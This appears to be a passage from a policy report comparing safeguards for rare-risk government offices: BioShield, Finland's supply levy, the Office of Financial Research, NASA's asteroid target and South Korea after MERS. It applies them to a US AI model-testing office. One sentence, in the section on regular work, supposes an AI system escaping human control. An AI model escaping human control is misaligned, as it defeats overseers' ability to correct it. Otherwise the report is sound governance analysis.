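After the ten years ended, BioShield had to compete for money each year. Congress authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years, again about $560 million a year, but appropriated only $255 million for 2014. That was 23 percent less than HHS had been spending on average, though slightly more than the president had requested. The advance appropriation had paid for a decade of purchases but had not created a lasting commitment to continue them.

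CAISSI could use similar funding to commission tests that take years to build and to offer specialists longer contracts. The House bill would authorise $120 million over six years. Congress could appropriate that money all at once and release it in stages, as it did with BioShield. But CAISSI would have to spend it at a reasonable pace or expect to lose it. Advance funding also would not stop a commerce secretary from removing the director or withholding reports.

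### Finland's levy and its expired masks

Finland pays for its emergency stocks with a special fee on energy. Its National Emergency Supply Agency manages a fund of about €2 billion, mostly held as stockpiled goods, according to the agency's *Funding*. The fee goes straight to the fund, so emergency purchases of fuel or grain do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money in every budget.

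The fund proved useful in 2020, when it paid to keep cargo ships running early in the pandemic. The National Audit Office of Finland judged that the country had mostly succeeded in protecting its supplies, but that protective equipment for health care had been the biggest problem.

Finland's health ministry opened the stockpile on 23 March 2020. It planned to divide the first supplies among five hospital districts by population and later ones by need (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *The Finnish State will ensure the sufficiency of protective equipment*, 2020). But some of the respirators were left over from 2009 and had expired. Arja Juvonen, an opposition member of parliament, complained in a written question that some had expired in 2012 and that their rubber loops were deteriorating (Eduskunta, 2020).

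The minister's reply, Eduskunta's *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen* (2020), explained that the agency had neither rotated nor destroyed the respirators. It rotated its regular stocks continuously but had never meant to keep a permanent reserve of these respirators. No law directly required it to stock such equipment, and the national pandemic plan left that mainly to health care providers. So although the agency was well funded, it let the respirators expire because replacing them was nobody's regular job, which is much the same reason HHS let its masks expire. Finland was luckier, because a research laboratory tested the respirators in February 2020 and found they still gave adequate protection.

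The agency did worse at buying new masks. Two million masks from China turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and the agency's head, Tomi Lounema, resigned in April. AFP's *Finland encourages use of face masks in policy turnaround* (2020) reports that he first blamed the chaotic Chinese market, but that the agency had bought the masks outside official channels, through a businessman with a history of bankruptcies and a former reality television star. The audit office later advised the agency to plan ahead so that it would have enough skilled buyers in a crisis.

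The levy's annual revenue, adjusted for inflation, has almost halved since the early 2000s and no longer covers the cost of stockpiling, according to the National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025). Other parts of government had also come to rely on the fund. For example, it paid salaries at the national cyber security centre because some agencies had not budgeted for their own critical work.

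In April 2026, Finland shifted the fee that funds its emergency stockpile from mainly fossil fuels to mainly electricity, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). The agency expects revenue to rise from €66 million in 2026 to €92 million in 2027. The same law moved the agency's operating costs, about €25 million a year, to the national budget. The stockpile still has its own income, but funding for the agency's operations now depends more on yearly budget decisions.

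### The Office of Financial Research

The US Office of Financial Research (OFR) is a rare-risk office for financial crises. Congress created it in 2010 to collect data and study threats to the financial system, mainly for a council of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. Fees on large financial companies fund it, so it needs no annual appropriation, but it has still lost most of its staff. The figures below come from the OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* and count part-time staff as fractions.

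| Fiscal year | Staff | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | 70.5 |
| 2023 | 134 | 98.9 |
| 2024 | 162 | 119.1 |
| 2025 | 189 | 100.5 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | 85.5 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | 62.0 |

The Treasury's Office of Financial Research has gone through two large reductions. Kutler (2026), in *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*, reports that its workforce fell from 210 to 152 in fiscal year 2018 and that it cut another 40 posts soon afterwards. The Biden administration rebuilt the office, and the second Trump administration began cutting it again in 2025.

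Fees did not protect the office, because the Treasury can cut its budget and collect less in fees. Fee income falls from $94.2 million in 2025 to an estimated $52.0 million in 2027. The cuts do not reduce the federal deficit, because financial companies pay the fees (Government Executive, *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*, 2026).

The law protected the office's existence better. Congressional Republicans tried to all but eliminate it in 2025, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that their bill could not include the provision. The Treasury shrank the office instead. It is keeping the two centres the law requires, with 10 staff instead of 29 in the data centre and 24 instead of 40 in the research centre. Kutler notes that the office has had no confirmed permanent director since 2022.

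Supporters of the cuts argue that the office duplicates other agencies' work. The Federal Reserve, for example, publishes two reports a year on financial stability. But the office had recently begun collecting data on a $5 trillion-plus part of the short-term lending market that regulators could not previously see. That was clearly not duplication, although it does not prove that the office needed 189 people. More than 50 former officials and academics, including two former heads of the Federal Reserve, opposed eliminating the office.

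Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 to set minimum staff and budget levels for the office. The law that created OPPR, the White House pandemic office, also set no such minimums. If AI developers paid fees to support CAISSI, Congress would need to set the rate and a minimum budget in law, or the commerce secretary could lower both. The rate would also have to rise with inflation.

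### NASA's asteroid target

NASA's annual spending on asteroid work rose from about $3 million in 2008 to $138 million in 2023, although no asteroid had caused a major disaster in modern times. Congress had given NASA a legal target that anyone could check, which is unusual for a rare-risk programme.

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of nearby asteroids and comets at least one kilometre wide within ten years. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* reports that NASA succeeded. In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed that target, and by April 2025 it had found about 45 percent, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

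Congress provided no funding for the target, and the survey made little progress for years (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). The first large funding increases came when the Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. SpacePolicyOnline attributes more of the increase to the meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. The meteor probably did raise interest, but spending had already begun to rise.

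The target later became more useful for defending the programme. In 2022 NASA planned to delay NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids. SpaceNews reported that two space societies told Congress NASA would need another 30 years to reach the 90 percent target without the telescope. That year Congress ordered NASA to prioritise the telescope and to report annually until it met the target. The launch still slipped from 2026 to 2028, and funding constraints helped raise the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

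The programme has since survived a harder budget fight. In January 2026 Congress rejected most of a proposed 25 percent cut to NASA, according to The Washington Times (2026). But NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon* reports that layoffs at the laboratory that manages the telescope removed project leaders and hardware staff.

A measurable target can bind a government better than a duty to keep an office open. A president can meet that duty on paper while the office has no staff, as happened with OPPR. NASA cannot hide the gap between the 45 percent of asteroids found and its 90 percent target by appointing a director or renaming an office, because the gap closes only as more asteroids are found. The 45 percent is an estimate, since NASA does not know exactly how many asteroids exist, but it is good enough to show that the work is far from finished.

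People outside the agency also need to check that it does the work. The law required HHS to review the stockpile every year, but HHS still skipped three reviews. Astronomers and space societies follow the asteroid count closely, whereas few people outside the government would have noticed a missing stockpile review.

The choice of measure also matters. The Office of Financial Research reported exceeding its performance targets in the year it lost 47 percent of its workforce. The targets covered tasks that a shrinking staff could still manage, such as updating its public monitors and answering regulators' requests on time, but did not measure whether the office would notice the next crisis.

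For CAISSI, Congress could set a target for the share of powerful new models that it tests before release. If American developers released 20 such models in a year and CAISSI tested 13, its score would be 65 percent. But CAISSI could meet the target with superficial tests, so outside specialists would have to check a sample of them. It would also need a legal right to see the models, since it would be unfair to blame the office for a company's refusal. The score would start again every year, whereas an asteroid found in 2010 still counts toward the target for finding asteroids.

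### Regular work

Regular use keeps skills and supplies from going stale. Finland rotated its ordinary stocks but not its masks. Sell and Watson (2013) found that about 88 percent of the US biodefence budget proposed for fiscal year 2014 would also serve other purposes, such as science and health care. Such programmes have more users who would object to a cut.

Testing models before release can keep CAISI prepared for an emergency. Its staff learn in advance whom to call at each company and which of their own methods no longer work.

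Regular work can take up the time an office needs to prepare for rare catastrophes. Suppose an office has 30 testers who each work 45 weeks a year, or 1,350 staff-weeks in total, and testing one model takes 60 staff-weeks. Testing 15 models a year leaves 450 staff-weeks for other work, but testing 22 leaves only 30. If the number of models grew by less than half, the office would have almost no time to plan for an AI system that escapes human control, even though it would look busier and more successful than before.

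Congress or the director could reserve a fixed share of staff time for dangers that no current model poses, but that rule would be hard to enforce when a company wants results within days. Regular exercises with other agencies may work better, because it is awkward to cancel on people who have set aside the time.

### Pay, career posts and reserves

Pay limits what any office for AI risk can do. The Office of Financial Research spent $57.7 million on salaries and benefits in fiscal year 2025, or about $305,000 per employee. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The leading AI companies can pay much more. CAISI may still attract people who want to do public service or work with classified information, but it cannot rely on them to stay for decades.

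Roll Call reports that the House bill would cap the number of technical experts at CAISSI, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, acknowledged that the right number was not yet clear. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. Keeping them is also a problem, since even CAISSI's directors have not stayed long.

Career posts help an office survive a change of president, as Beth Cameron's did in 2017. But GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) describes how agencies in 2025 offered staff incentives to resign, laid others off and dismissed many who were still on probation. The workforce of 22 major agencies fell by nearly 256,000, or more than 11 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026. New offices are especially exposed to such dismissals because many of their staff are still on probation. Incentives to resign can also lead an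 office's best people to leave, because they can most easily find other work.

Reserve staff cost less than permanent ones. ASPR's medical teams are mostly doctors and nurses with ordinary jobs who become federal employees when the government calls them up. This works well in a hurricane, when most of the country is unaffected, but in a pandemic their own hospitals need them too.

CAISI could build a reserve of testers at universities and national laboratories, with contracts and security clearances arranged in advance. Specialists from AI companies would know the systems best but could not fairly judge their own employer's model or a competitor's. A reserve also needs enough permanent staff to organise it. NASA's planetary defence office works with observatories and other agencies around the world, but in May 2025 it had only one full-time civil servant and a contractor to oversee this work.

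### South Korea after MERS

South Korea is the best example of a country that made lasting changes after an outbreak. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS back from the Middle East, and the disease spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, which frightened the public and made it harder to find people at risk.

Afterwards, South Korea gave the head of its disease control agency the rank of vice-minister, set up an emergency operations centre and trained more outbreak investigators. It also changed its laws so that health officials could obtain phone location and card payment records to trace contacts, and regulators could approve a diagnostic test in an emergency before it had gone through normal licensing.

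South Korea kept using these arrangements. In 2018 another traveller brought in MERS, and officials stopped it from spreading. In December 2019 the disease control agency held an exercise about an unknown coronavirus from China. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases of COVID-19, officials asked more than 20 companies to develop tests. They approved the first one on 4 February, 25 days before the FDA relaxed its rules for American laboratories.

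Much of the advantage came from deciding before the outbreak who could approve a test and what evidence a company needed. South Korea also had strong diagnostics companies, so the law alone does not explain the speed.

The reforms were less than five years old when COVID-19 arrived, and many of the officials remembered MERS. We don't yet know whether the reforms would last through two decades without a major outbreak. They also reduced privacy, and some early COVID-19 alerts revealed so much about patients' movements that other people could guess their identities.

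An American AI law could settle similar questions in advance, such as who may order a company to suspend a dangerous model, what evidence is required, and how soon a court must review the order. Maintaining this power would need few staff in quiet years. Narrow limits on it might also be easier to agree on before an emergency than during one.

### Audits that name someone

Auditors can follow up on problems after the officials who caused them have left. In 2014 NASA's inspector general found that the asteroid programme lacked resources and a proper management structure. NASA created its planetary defence office two years later. In 2025 the auditors found much the same weakness, because one person was still in charge of a programme that had grown much larger.

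NASA's Office of Inspector General made six recommendations to two senior officials and said it would close each one only after verifying the work. The planned fixes include a governance structure for the office it reviewed and a long-term plan. The Inspector General cannot make NASA hire anyone, but it has made the 11-year delay public. GAO's recommendations on biodefence exercises, by contrast, lapsed along with the committee that was supposed to carry them out.

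Outside auditors are also useful when internal checks fail. The National Audit Office of Finland found that since 2020 the head of the emergency supply agency had set almost all of the agency's internal rules, and that the board had not carried out some of its legal duties on risk management. The auditors addressed each of their five recommendations to a particular ministry or to the agency.

An annual audit of CAISI could list every serious finding about a model, the official responsible for acting on it and the deadline. If the government reorganised the office, unfinished items would pass to a named successor. Auditors with security clearances could also read reports that the White House keeps from the public. The House Science Committee has approved a separate, weaker bill for a voluntary programme to track AI flaws.

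### Proposals for AI offices

The main proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly deal with CAISI's authority, legal status and access to models. They do less to protect its funding and staff.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in September 2025 requiring developers of the most advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Companies that deployed a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The requirement would solve the problem of access, but it could also leave two federal offices competing for the same few specialists.

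CNAS calls for a single lead office and regular exercises, which would address failures that weakened pandemic preparedness. Obernolte's bill would still leave CAISSI's budget to be decided each year, and the private auditors in his broader draft with Lori Trahan might be reluctant to criticise the companies that pay them. Carpenter's insurance requirement could also give insurers a reason to want accurate tests, but they have little past data and might exclude severe AI risks from their policies.

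Foster's idea of minimum staffing was written for financial regulation, but it addresses how OPPR lost its staff more directly than any of these safeguards. Congress could add it to Obernolte's bill fairly easily.

### What protection costs

Protected money can be hard to use in a different emergency. In 2009, during the H1N1 influenza pandemic, Obama asked Congress to let HHS buy influenza countermeasures from the BioShield account. Congress refused, and a Senate committee strongly urged the government not to use the account for influenza. The refusal was defensible because the risk of an anthrax attack remained and Congress could pay for influenza countermeasures separately, but it prevented HHS from using a large preparedness fund during a pandemic.

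A rigid law could do more harm for AI than for anthrax, because AI changes faster. A list of tests written in 2026 might be useless by 2030. Congress could avoid this by setting in law the share of models CAISSI must test and letting technical staff revise the tests.

Industry funding creates a different problem, because companies that pay for an office may press for easy tests, or for expensive ones that smaller competitors cannot afford. They may also want a weak office because it costs them less. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, called the cuts at the Office of Financial Research "a giveaway to Wall Street". A fee set by law would give companies less room to bargain, but they could still lobby Congress to change it.

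Strong safeguards can also keep a useless office open. If other agencies did all of CAISSI's work better, a minimum staff of 50 would waste 50 people's time. A reasonable compromise is a fixed term with an outside review before it ends. The reviewers could ask whether the office had found dangers that others missed and whether its results had changed any decisions. Keeping an unnecessary office for five extra years at $20 million a year would cost $100 million, less than the government planned to spend on masks and other supplies in 2006. Closing a useful office by mistake could cost far more, so it makes sense to let the office continue if Congress hasn't acted by the end of the term.

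### Safeguards and the declines they address

| Safeguard | Protects against | Where it held | Where it failed | Possible use for CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance appropriation | Yearly budget cuts | BioShield, 2004 to 2008 | BioShield from 2009, and after it expired | Several years' money, released in stages |
| Levy or fee | Competition with more popular spending | Finland in 2020 | Office of Financial Research; Finland's levy lost value | A rate set in law that rises with prices |
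| Measurable target | Neglect that voters do not notice | NASA's survey of the largest asteroids | NASA's 2005 target had no money for years | Share of powerful models tested before release |
| Minimum staff | Reorganisation that empties an office | Little tested | OPPR and the Office of Financial Research had no minimum | A minimum number of technical staff |
| Regular work | Fading skills and expired goods | Finland's rotated stocks | Finland's unrotated masks | Testing new models, with time reserved for rarer dangers |
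| Career posts and reserves | Loss of experienced people | ASPR's medical teams in hurricanes | Federal staff cuts in 2025 | Outside testers with contracts and clearances |
| Powers agreed in advance | Confusion about who may act | South Korea's test approvals in 2020 | American testing rules in 2020 | A limited power to suspend a dangerous model |
| Outside audits | Warnings that nobody has to act on | NASA created an office after the 2014 audit | The office still had one civil servant in 2025 | A named official and a deadline for each finding |
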